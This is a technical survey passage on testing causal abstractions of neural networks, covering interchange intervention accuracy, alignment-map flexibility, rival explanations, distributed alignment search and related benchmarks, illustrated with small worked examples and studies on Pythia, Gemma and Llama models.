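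The mean error depends on which interventions are tested. Suppose the failing 2% are exactly the interventions that involve one kind of sentence. If half of another test set consists of such sentences, the mean error rises from 0.02 to 0.5, even though the network and the explanation are the same. The worst-case error is 1 on both test sets, but it is hard to measure on a large network, where researchers can only sample interventions. If one intervention in 100,000 fails, a random sample of 10,000 will miss the failure about 90% of the time.

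Worst-case error can also be too strict. Beckers and colleagues point out that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude rare low-level cases, as when we apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. They also note that one high-level intervention can usually be carried out in many low-level ways, some of which we ignore. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. They therefore propose an intermediate measure. For each high-level intervention, it averages the error over the background conditions and the likely ways of carrying out the intervention. It then takes the largest of these averages.

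This measure can distinguish explanations that have the same IIA. Suppose a variable has 50 equally common values. In one network, every swap that sets the variable to one particular value fails and all others succeed. In another, 2% of the swaps to each value fail. Both networks have a mean error of 0.02, but the intermediate measure gives an error of 1 for the first, where the high-level model is always wrong about one value, and 0.02 for the second. The two cases call for different repairs, because something is wrong with how the high-level model treats that value in the first network, while the errors in the second may be noise or may come from a missing variable.

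### Merges that lose information

A high-level model can be useful even if it merges values with different effects. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, a customer's claim succeeds 90% of the time under one of two cheap insurance plans, 10% under the other, and 90% under an expensive plan. An analyst who keeps only the distinction between cheap and expensive violates the abstract invariance condition, because "give the customer a cheap plan" could mean a 90% or a 10% chance of success.

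This high-level model is not an abstraction under the older definitions. Xia and Bareinboim generalise those definitions to projected abstractions. They split the merged variable into a part the model keeps and a part it loses, and treat the lost part as a source of randomness in whatever the variable affects. An intervention on the high-level variable then represents a range of low-level interventions, each with some probability.

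Merging a variable's values can create new dependencies. In the example, one company offers the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and another company does the reverse. If each company keeps its usual mix, customers with cheap plans succeed 74% of the time at the first company (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% of the time at the second. The company affects success only through the plan in the low-level model, but in the high-level model it also matters among customers in the same price class, so simplifying the plan variable makes the rule for success more complicated.

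The approach lets us reason consistently with a lossy variable, but it does not show that the variable is a good one. In the earlier example, the output is 1 when S is at least 2. If the four values of S are equally likely, the output is 1 half the time whether S is even or odd. The odd-even model is then correct in a probabilistic sense, and it implies that the variable it keeps makes no difference to the output. We should prefer a model that groups the values as {0, 1} and {2, 3}, but only because we also want a retained variable to help predict something.

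The probabilities matter for neural networks too. An interchange intervention sets a lossy variable by copying activations from a source input, so the mix of source inputs determines which low-level values represent each high-level value. Changing that mix changes the predicted effects.

### Testing only states that inputs can produce

A strong abstraction must hold for every intervention that τ can translate, including those that set activations to values that never arise when the network runs. Since activations are continuous, nobody can test all of these interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues define a weaker notion called input-restricted abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), and they say practitioners typically use this one. It only covers interventions that set part of the network to a value that part takes on some input, either in an ordinary run or while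 other parts are held at values obtained in the same way.

The restriction has a practical reason. Geiger and colleagues explain that researchers usually don't write down in advance which activations stand for which value of a variable. Instead, they run the network and the high-level model on the same input and match the activations to the variable's value on that input. This procedure gives no meaning to activations that no input produces. It also fails if two inputs produce the same activations at the chosen place but different values of the variable, because then the place does not carry the variable and the abstraction does not hold.

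The restriction applies separately to each part that the researcher sets, so the whole network can still end up in a state that no input produces. For example, if we run the adder on [1, 3, 5] and set S to 9, we use an ordinary value of S, but no ordinary run combines it with the inputs 1 and 3. We need such combinations to tell whether the network uses S or computes the answer from x and y in some other way, although some people might object that even interchange interventions then test unnatural states.

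Input-restricted tests do not show how the network behaves when someone pushes an activation outside its usual range. Suppose an adder stores S, which runs from 0 to 18 for digits, in one unit, and outputs that unit's value plus z if the value is at most 18 and 0 if it is higher. Every interchange intervention succeeds, so the IIA is 100%. A researcher might then add 10 to the unit to raise the answer by 10. On [9, 8, 1], this changes the unit from 17 to 27, and the output falls from 18 to 0. The high-level model has not made a false prediction, since 27 is not one of its values for S, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on it to control the network. Replacing an activation with zero carries the same risk if no input produces zero there.

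Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, even the input-restricted condition does not rule out any algorithm for the task if researchers may use any alignment map.

### Requiring an abstraction to hold across environments

In this literature, an environment is a probability distribution over a model's background conditions. For a deterministic neural network, it amounts to a distribution over inputs. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, observe that exact transformation assumes one fixed environment, while uniform transformation requires consistency in all of them. One fixed environment is a narrow basis for an explanation, and nobody can collect data from infinitely many. They propose requiring consistency over a chosen set of relevant environments.

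Their definition pairs every low-level environment in the set with every high-level one. Exact agreement is nearly impossible under this definition, because a single low-level distribution can't match two different high-level distributions, so the approximate version is the useful one. It covers the environment in which the researcher collected data and all environments within a chosen distance of it. The distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The method searches for the map τ with the smallest worst-case error over these environments, where the error in each environment is an average over interventions.

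A distance of zero gives the usual approach of learning from one environment, and a larger distance gives a stronger claim. Felekis and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones when the environment shifts and tolerates some mistakes in the map between interventions. They tested models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise, and considered only linear maps, so the results don't carry over directly to language models.

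The idea applies to the adder that stores the carried ten separately, where the model without the carry scored 100% on small numbers and 50.5% across all digits. If the set of environments had included both distributions, the worst-case error would have been at least 49.5%, and the researcher would have known that a variable was missing. But the researcher has to think of including larger numbers or choose a distance large enough to cover them, and no definition in this literature specifies how large that distance should be.

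## Proofs about whether the tests single out one set of variables

A high-level model can pass every test on a chosen set of inputs and still be wrong about what causes the output. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂. A hidden unit, X₃, copies X₁, and the output copies X₃, so X₂ has no effect on the output. If we test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), X₁ and X₂ always have the same value.

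The high-level model is a chain of three variables in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. If we match Y₁ to X₁, the chain describes the network correctly. But we can also match Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to the output. This second matching gives the right output on both inputs and passes every intervention on the middle variable. For example, if we run the network on (0, 0) and set X₃ to 1, the output becomes 1 and X₂ stays at 0, as the chain predicts. The IIA is 100%, although the chain now has X₂ as the cause of the output and X₂ has no effect on it. The matching fails on (1, 0), where the chain predicts 0 and the network returns 1. Over all four inputs, the IIA drops to 50%, because after a swap the network returns the source's X₁ while the chain predicts the source's X₂.

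One reply is to make the condition X₁ = X₂ part of the explanation. Networks often learn rules that work on nearly all inputs and fail on contrived ones, so we would lose many useful explanations if we required them to hold everywhere. Tests on a limited set of inputs also couldn't establish that an explanation holds everywhere. For any explanation that holds on those inputs, we can construct a second network that behaves identically on them but violates the explanation on a new input.

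The condition makes the chain's predictions correct, but the chain still misdescribes the network. Even on (0, 0), the output is 0 because X₁ is 0, while the chain attributes it to X₂. The chain would therefore mispredict the network's output on mixed inputs such as (1, 0). Both versions of the chain predict correctly when the condition holds, so the condition doesn't distinguish between them. This is easy to resolve here, because the network accepts (1, 0) even if its task never supplies it, and running it once on that input shows which variable matters. With a language model, the researcher first has to notice that two properties of the text always occur together.

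### How an alignment map can do the network's work

The choice of inputs causes the problem in this puzzle, since each variable corresponds to a single unit. A flexible alignment map can let a wrong algorithm pass even when the tests cover every input.

Suppose an adder computes T = y + z first and then adds x. At one layer, its first unit holds x, its second holds T, and its third holds a faint trace of y, 0.001y, which the rest of the network ignores. The output is the sum of the first two units. A researcher who believes that the network computes S = x + y first can redescribe the three units, u₁, u₂ and u₃, with three new quantities:

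$$p=u_1+1000\,u_3,\qquad q=u_2-1000\,u_3,\qquad r=u_3$$

On every ordinary input, p equals x + y and q equals z, and we can always work back from p, q and r to the units. With base [1, 3, 5] and source [4, 5, 6], the units hold 1, 8 and 0.003 on the base, so p is 4. The researcher sets p to 9, its value on the source, and translates back. The units now hold 6, 8 and 0.003, and the output is 14, as the researcher's model predicts. Every other pair works too, so the IIA is 100%. But the network never adds x and y on their own. The alignment map adds them and then produces activations that make the network return the right answer.

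Sutter and colleagues prove that a trick of this kind is available very widely. If researchers may use any one-to-one map, meaning any map that they can reverse, then every algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
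- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each high-level variable its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because a layer's activations identify the input, the map can give each variable assigned to that layer its own coordinate and keep the information about earlier variables in the remaining coordinates. A swap then produces a new combination of coordinates, which the map has to turn back into activations. Every output can be produced by some activations, so the map can send the new combination to activations that make the network return the algorithm's answer. The inputs are countable, so there are only countably many combinations, and a layer of real-valued units has room for all of them.

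Without the trace of y, our adder would violate the second assumption. The inputs [1, 3, 5] and [1, 4, 4] would both leave 1 and 8 in the two remaining units, and no map could recover x + y from those. Large networks may rarely discard information this completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory for a language model with a large vocabulary, though it seems to hold in practice.

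The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Constructing it takes perfect information about the activations and the network, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. They ran experiments to test whether anyone can learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### High scores on untrained networks

They first trained a small network with three layers and 16 units per hidden layer on a version of the task with two pairs of objects. Each object is a list of four numbers, and the network got more than 99% of its answers right. They tested three algorithms against it. The first compares each pair and then compares the results. The second compares only the first pair and does everything else in a single step. The third just copies the first object and then computes the answer.

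For each algorithm, they tried three kinds of alignment map: sets of individual units, rotations, and non-linear maps computed by a second neural network that is reversible by design. With rotations, the two algorithms that compare pairs had substantially lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the original research on this task. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The drop with rotations therefore may not show that the network makes its comparisons early.

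The algorithm that copies the first object scored near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a better map could raise the score considerably. Further tests suggested that the activations contain the object and that the non-linear map was too small to use it, so the low score is weak evidence against the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then ran the test on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that makes both comparisons. As training went on, the IIA of simpler maps gradually caught up.

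The results for language models were more extreme. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. After training, it fitted the two smallest models less well, possibly because their activations had collapsed into fewer directions and the map could no longer reach the necessary information.

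A perfect IIA is suspect when the network cannot do the task. If base and source are the same input, an untrained network gives its usual wrong answer, so an exact abstraction is impossible. Random samples contain few such pairs, so these failures hardly affect the IIA. Researchers can catch this by reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA. If the IIA is much higher, the map is probably computing part of the task's solution.

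Testing on new data can also expose the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low because what the map had learned about the training names did not carry over to the new ones. This limits what the other experiments show, since a map that fails on new names gives no reason to believe that the network implements the algorithm. It also means that a test set drawn from the same names as the training set is too easy.

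### Counting the explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can arise even without a powerful map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the candidates and count how many passed. They distinguish two approaches. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they first propose an algorithm and then search the network for places that could carry its variables, as in the studies that use IIA.

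Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. For the where-then-what approach, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They accepted a circuit if it computed XOR with perfect accuracy, and 85 circuits did.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read the units of each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the activations. Often more than one reading fits. Suppose a unit holds a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count only 0 as "false", the unit computes OR, and if we count only 2 as "true", it computes AND. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each. This is an undercount, because they ignored gates spread over several units.

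For the what-then-where approach, the researchers tested two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either is true. Both algorithms had mappings onto the network with an IIA of 100%, for a total of 159 after the researchers removed redundant ones. They therefore could not tell from the IIA which algorithm the network used or where it used it.

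As the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. These medians leave out networks in which the researchers found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

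We can't extrapolate these counts to language models. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some random noise that the researchers added, so each candidate gets few distinct tests. Many of the candidates might fail on a richer task. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined its last few layers separately and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these still works when joined to all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. So a larger network and more varied inputs do not remove the problem by themselves, at least for circuits.

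Whether the problem matters depends on what we want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but predict the same result for every experiment. Two explanations of a network, however, may agree only about the swaps that someone has tried, and then the choice between them matters when we use one to predict the result of a new swap. Preferring the simplest candidate did not single out one explanation in these networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different algorithm only because it needs one more unit.

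### Restricting the alignment maps

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations, so that it is once again possible for a test to fail. When Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training, the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, long before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The IIA with linear maps rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

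We have good reason to prefer such maps, because a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and so can read a quantity directly if it lies along a direction. If we need a deep network to extract the quantity, the next layer probably can't use it in that form. Rotations also preserve lengths, so they can't amplify information that the network doesn't use. The map that gave the wrong algorithm a perfect score in our adder was linear, but it multiplied the trace of y by 1,000, and no rotation of those three units can produce that score.

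The restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no reason why a system that computes non-linear functions must do so. They cite research that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can isolate the plane that a circle lies in, but other cases may be harder. If we assume linearity to run the test, we also can't use a high score to show that the variable is stored linearly. Even linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

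Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with evidence that a variable is stored linearly can use linear maps, while those without it have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who train probes have faced the same choice for years. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise and penalising complex probes, but have not agreed on a standard.

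Restricting the maps would not have ruled out the rival explanations in the two-input puzzle or the XOR network, because those explanations use the network's own units.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They borrow identification from econometrics, where it means that the data and a stated set of assumptions together determine the causal effect. They regard a high IIA as validation. It measures the results of interventions, and it supports a claim about the mechanism only under further assumptions. They list two for causal abstraction. The first is that the network and the high-level model still match under interventions. The second is that the search has found a real alignment and not a statistical artefact, which fails for the untrained Pythia models.

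They propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, the paper should offer a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is false, or a description of evidence that would count against it. It should also discuss how its conclusions would change.

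Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that this is not yet normal practice. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and eight wholly or partly used a validation score in place of them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. None had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 relied on validation scores in this way, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

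The second audit is weaker than it looks because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract could hardly contain a numbered section of assumptions. The coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how fully each one disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit did examine the main texts, but one person coded a deliberately chosen set of papers. It is decent evidence that prominent papers omit these statements, but it can't reliably show how common the omission is.

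Disclosure requires no particular theory of how networks store information, but it doesn't reduce the number of explanations that pass the tests. In the puzzle, the researcher would have to write "we tested only inputs with X₁ = X₂", and a reader could then ask about the input (1, 0). This works only if the researcher knows about the restriction. Lin and Liu also accept that disclosure sections could become boilerplate.

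### Accepting several explanations

If many explanations pass the tests, we can ask which ones differ in ways that matter. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to judge whether two networks work the same way without first working out what either does.

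Their procedure starts by making variants of each network, changing only components that do not affect the behaviour in question. A variant should therefore have the same interpretation as the original. They then check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. They repeat the comparison with the networks' roles reversed. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should win about half the time. With p as the share of comparisons it wins, the score is

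$$\text{congruity}=1-|2p-1|$$

This is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the network's own variant always wins.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

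Sun and Toneva then studied indirect object identification, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion parameters. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

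This approach gives us a question we can answer even when the algorithm is not unique. But to make the variants, we must already know which components are irrelevant, and in the XOR network that would have depended on which of 85 circuits we chose. The definition also needs a limit on alignment maps. Without one, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that almost every network implements every algorithm for its task, and all interpretations become equivalent.

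Equivalence also depends on the set of inputs. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two versions of the chain in our puzzle are equivalent, because no network could pass the test for one and fail it for the other. They stop being equivalent when we add (1, 0). Equivalence on the original two inputs may be enough for someone who cares only about those inputs, but it does not answer the complaint that one version names the wrong cause.

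### Recovering the variables from the network's structure

The most ambitious reply is to find conditions under which only one set of variables fits. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* assumes that the measured variables, such as the units of a network, affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors, which become the variables of the high-level model. Under this assumption, a table of zeros and ones recording which units affect which others has low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns generate all its rows. A first theorem shows that the factors form a valid abstraction, in the sense of a uniform transformation.

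Low rank alone doesn't make the factors unique, since we could split one factor into two without changing anything we can measure. The paper prevents this by also assuming that each factor has at least one unit that affects only that factor, and at least one unit that only that factor affects. It calls these units anchors.

Suppose there are two factors. The first affects units 4 and 5, and the second units 5 and 6. Unit 1 feeds only the first factor, unit 2 only the second, and unit 3 both. In the table, unit 1 therefore affects {4, 5}, unit 2 {5, 6}, and unit 3 {4, 5, 6}. The sets for units 1 and 2 contain no smaller set from the table, so they must belong to anchors, and they show what each factor affects. The set for unit 3 combines them. The columns show in the same way which units feed each factor. The second theorem shows that this always works when every factor has its anchors, though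 it doesn't determine the factors' names or order.

The table doesn't determine the factors' values. In general, we can replace a factor's values with any one-to-one relabelling and adjust the rest of the model to match. If each factor is a weighted sum of the units that feed it, a third theorem limits the possible relabellings to changes of scale and starting point. A method that looked for S in an adder might then find 2S + 3, which is good enough for most purposes.

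In simulations with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in the cases where the theory predicts recovery up to scale. In a subset of these simulations, the correlation was still between 0.64 and 0.70 after a random rotation mixed the true factors. The method does recover the individual factors, but the correlation is not hugely higher than with the rotated ones.

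The researchers also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in their 96 hidden units. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. Divisibility by 3 was much less clear. It scored 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, while irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may use some other method that works only up to a million. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the answer as expected, so these correlations have the same weakness as a probe's results.

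If its assumptions hold, this approach restores uniqueness without anyone having to guess the algorithm first. But the assumptions are demanding. We have to know the number of factors in advance. An ordinary layer also connects every unit to every unit in the next, so anchors can exist only if many of those connections have no real effect. Learning the table from data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. The two-input puzzle violates this assumption because, once we know X₂, learning X₁ gives us no more information about the output, even though X₁ is its cause.

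## Experiments that search a network for a proposed variable

Few networks clearly meet the assumptions that would let us recover variables from structure alone, so most experimenters still start by guessing a high-level model. They then pick a layer and look for a part of its activations that behaves like the proposed variable under interchange interventions. Early studies tested candidate locations one at a time and considered only whole units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn directions in activation space.

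### How distributed alignment search works

One example is the adder that stores S = x + y along a direction. Its two hidden units hold 0.8S + 0.6z and 0.6S − 0.8z, and its output is 1.4 times the first unit minus 0.2 times the second. The base is again [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6].

1. The researcher proposes S as a variable. After a swap of S, the high-level model predicts 9 + 5 = 14.
2. The network runs on both inputs. The units hold 6.2 and −1.6 on the base, and 10.8 and 0.6 on the source.
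3. A rotation turns each pair of unit values into new coordinates. The right rotation gives (4, 5) for the base and (9, 6) for the source, so the first coordinate holds S and the second holds z.
4. The researcher copies the first k coordinates from the source to the base. With k = 1, the result is (9, 5).
5. Reversing the rotation turns (9, 5) back into unit values, 10.2 and 1.4. The rest of the network runs on these and returns 14.
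6. The training procedure compares the output with the prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs.

The search starts from a random rotation, which usually gives wrong answers. Training changes only the rotation, and the network's own weights stay fixed. In symbols, the swap replaces the base activations with

$$h' = h_b + R\,\big(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b\big)$$

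where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. The k columns of R are the learned directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

The rotation is trained only to match the output that the high-level model predicts after each swap, so a wrong model supplies wrong targets. If no rotation can produce those outputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stays low. The final score should come from pairs not used in the search, because a rotation of a large layer has many parameters and can fit its training pairs by chance. The main tables in the first DAS paper report scores on the training pairs, but later researchers have generally held some pairs back for testing.

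Researchers set k before running gradient descent, which doesn't change it. They usually try several values and keep the best. For the task with two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 units per layer, and the IIA in the first layer rose from 88% to 97% to 100% as they raised k from 1 to 2 to 8.

A higher k makes a high score easier to get and less informative. In the adder, k = 2 would swap the whole layer and return 15, so the researcher would see the mistake in the score. But if z were the same in every base and source, swapping the whole layer would pass every test, and the researcher would conclude that both units together represent S. A high score is therefore better evidence when k is small. When k is large, the tests need to include cases in which the other variables also differ between base and source.

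In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable while it learns the rotation. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was large for such experiments at the time.

### Comparing rival variables

DAS tests one high-level model at a time, so a score is more informative when compared with the scores of rival models. Geiger and colleagues tested three models for the task with two pairs. The model that keeps both comparisons reached 100% in the first layer. The model that keeps only the identity of the first object stayed close to chance (50%). A brute-force search over groups of units in the first layer scored no higher than 60% for the model that keeps both comparisons.

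The third model, which keeps only the comparison of the first pair, scored up to 99%. Removing one variable from the first model gives the third, so this score doesn't count against the first. Both models approximate the network well, and the first, which has two variables, makes more predictions.

A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. A version of BERT judged pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". The high-level model has one variable for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 directions for each variable, the IIA at the ninth layer was 100%.

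Geiger and colleagues then used a second rotation to search within the directions that represented the relation between the words. These directions split almost perfectly into one part for the first word and one for the second, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. So BERT had stored both "taxi" and "car", and had not yet replaced them with the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the tests could not distinguish the relation from the two words that determine it. The same check on the network that compares objects gave an IIA of only about 51%, which supports the claim that its first layer stores whether the objects match.

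They also ran DAS on untrained networks whose accuracy on the two-pair task was at chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They concluded that DAS cannot build a new behaviour out of random structure, but the result for wide layers suggests the weaker conclusion that it can't do so when there is little random structure to search.

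*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods using fixed models, inputs and scores. It has four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. In one part, each method must find a given variable in a model's activations. The researchers discard questions that the model answers wrongly, so the scores only reflect how it reaches correct answers.

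The benchmark uses source inputs chosen so that swapping different candidate variables leads to different predicted outputs. In the multiple-choice tasks, the high-level model computes the position of the correct answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has options A to D with D correct, and the source question has options P to S with Q, the second option, correct. The high-level model predicts B, the second letter in the base, if we swap the position, and Q if we swap the letter. An output of D would mean the swap had no effect.

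Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that learn which ready-made features to swap. These features were neurons (single coordinates of the activations), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and the features of sparse autoencoders. The table gives the IIA for the position of the answer in the easier science questions and for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Each entry is a percentage averaged over layers, with the value for the best layer in brackets.

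| Method | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Chosen neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Chosen principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |

DAS did best overall, but it did worse than the simpler methods for the carry in Gemma. This is odd, because a rotation can isolate any principal component that those methods can choose. Training probably failed to find the best rotation, so a low DAS score doesn't prove that no rotation would work.

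Mueller and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. For the letter of the answer in Gemma, for instance, the features averaged 70% and neurons 82%. The comparison somewhat favours DAS, because it learns its directions for the variable in question, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without being trained for a particular task, but neurons have no such advantage over the features.

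High IIA shows that a swap changes what it should. *RAVEL* (2024), another benchmark, also tests whether the swap leaves other attributes unchanged. Its tasks concern entities with several attributes, such as a city's continent and language. If we swap the directions for the continent from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, the network should place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. A method's score is a weighted average of how well it meets the first requirement, called Cause, and the second, called Iso (for isolation).

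A method that swaps the whole representation would get 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, and a method that swaps nothing would get the reverse. With equal weights, both would average 50%, so neither would score well. The requirement also guards against a k that is too large. But a perfect score may be impossible, since it may not be possible to change one attribute in a network without changing another. In that case the researcher should probably keep a single variable that covers both attributes.

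### How Llama adds months

Rival variables can also differ in how finely they distinguish values. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggests that Llama might move six steps round the circle to February. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. The first method needs a variable with 12 values, while the second needs a variable for the sum, which distinguishes 2 from 14.

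Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where Llama combines the two inputs. Just before the block of neurons in layer 18, at the last position of the prompt, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add with an IIA above 95%. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and they could now swap the answer with an IIA of 100%. They saw the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

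The perfect score for the answer fits both accounts. Every sum corresponds to one month, so within questions about months, swapping the sum has the same effect as swapping the month. To separate the accounts, the researchers swapped activations between tasks. If we copy the activation for the answer from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt, the circle account predicts an output of 2 or "February", while the other account predicts 14.

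Llama returned the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of these swaps, and never a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, produced different numbers. Swaps from addition into the other tasks also worked. For example, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February". With swaps at layer 18, Llama gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it did so about as often as it answers correctly without any intervention.

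The finer variable also explains some of Llama's mistakes. When Llama failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", swaps into addition prompts still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases Llama had added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month. A high-level model with only 12 values for the answer could not describe this kind of error.

Feucht and colleagues then identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block, that compute the sum as a combination of repeating signals with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. To steer Llama's answers by changing these signals directly, they had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal, which suggests the signals are only part of the mechanism. The swaps between tasks are better evidence, even though a sizeable share failed.

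### Swaps through a dormant pathway

A swap can also give the predicted output by a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem. For example, suppose an input x is either 1 or −1, and a layer has three units. The first holds x but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 on every input, but changing it can change the output. The third also holds x and normally determines the output. The output is positive if twice the second unit plus the third is above 0, and negative otherwise.

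The right place for the variable x is the third unit, but swapping along a direction made up of equal parts of the first and second units also gives an IIA of 100%. With x = −1 in the base and x = 1 in the source, the units hold (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1). The swap changes the base to (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes positive, as the high-level model predicts. The opposite swap works too. Neither swap changes the third unit. Both take the value of x from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and use it to activate the second, which is normally 0.

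A rotation is enough for this trick, so restricting researchers to rotations, the usual defence against overly powerful alignment maps, does not prevent it. Rotations cannot amplify a weak signal, but no amplification is needed here because the first unit carries x at full strength.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues consider such a direction unfaithful because it relies on activity that the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine variable can also lie partly along ignored directions. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the Makelov and Wu papers.

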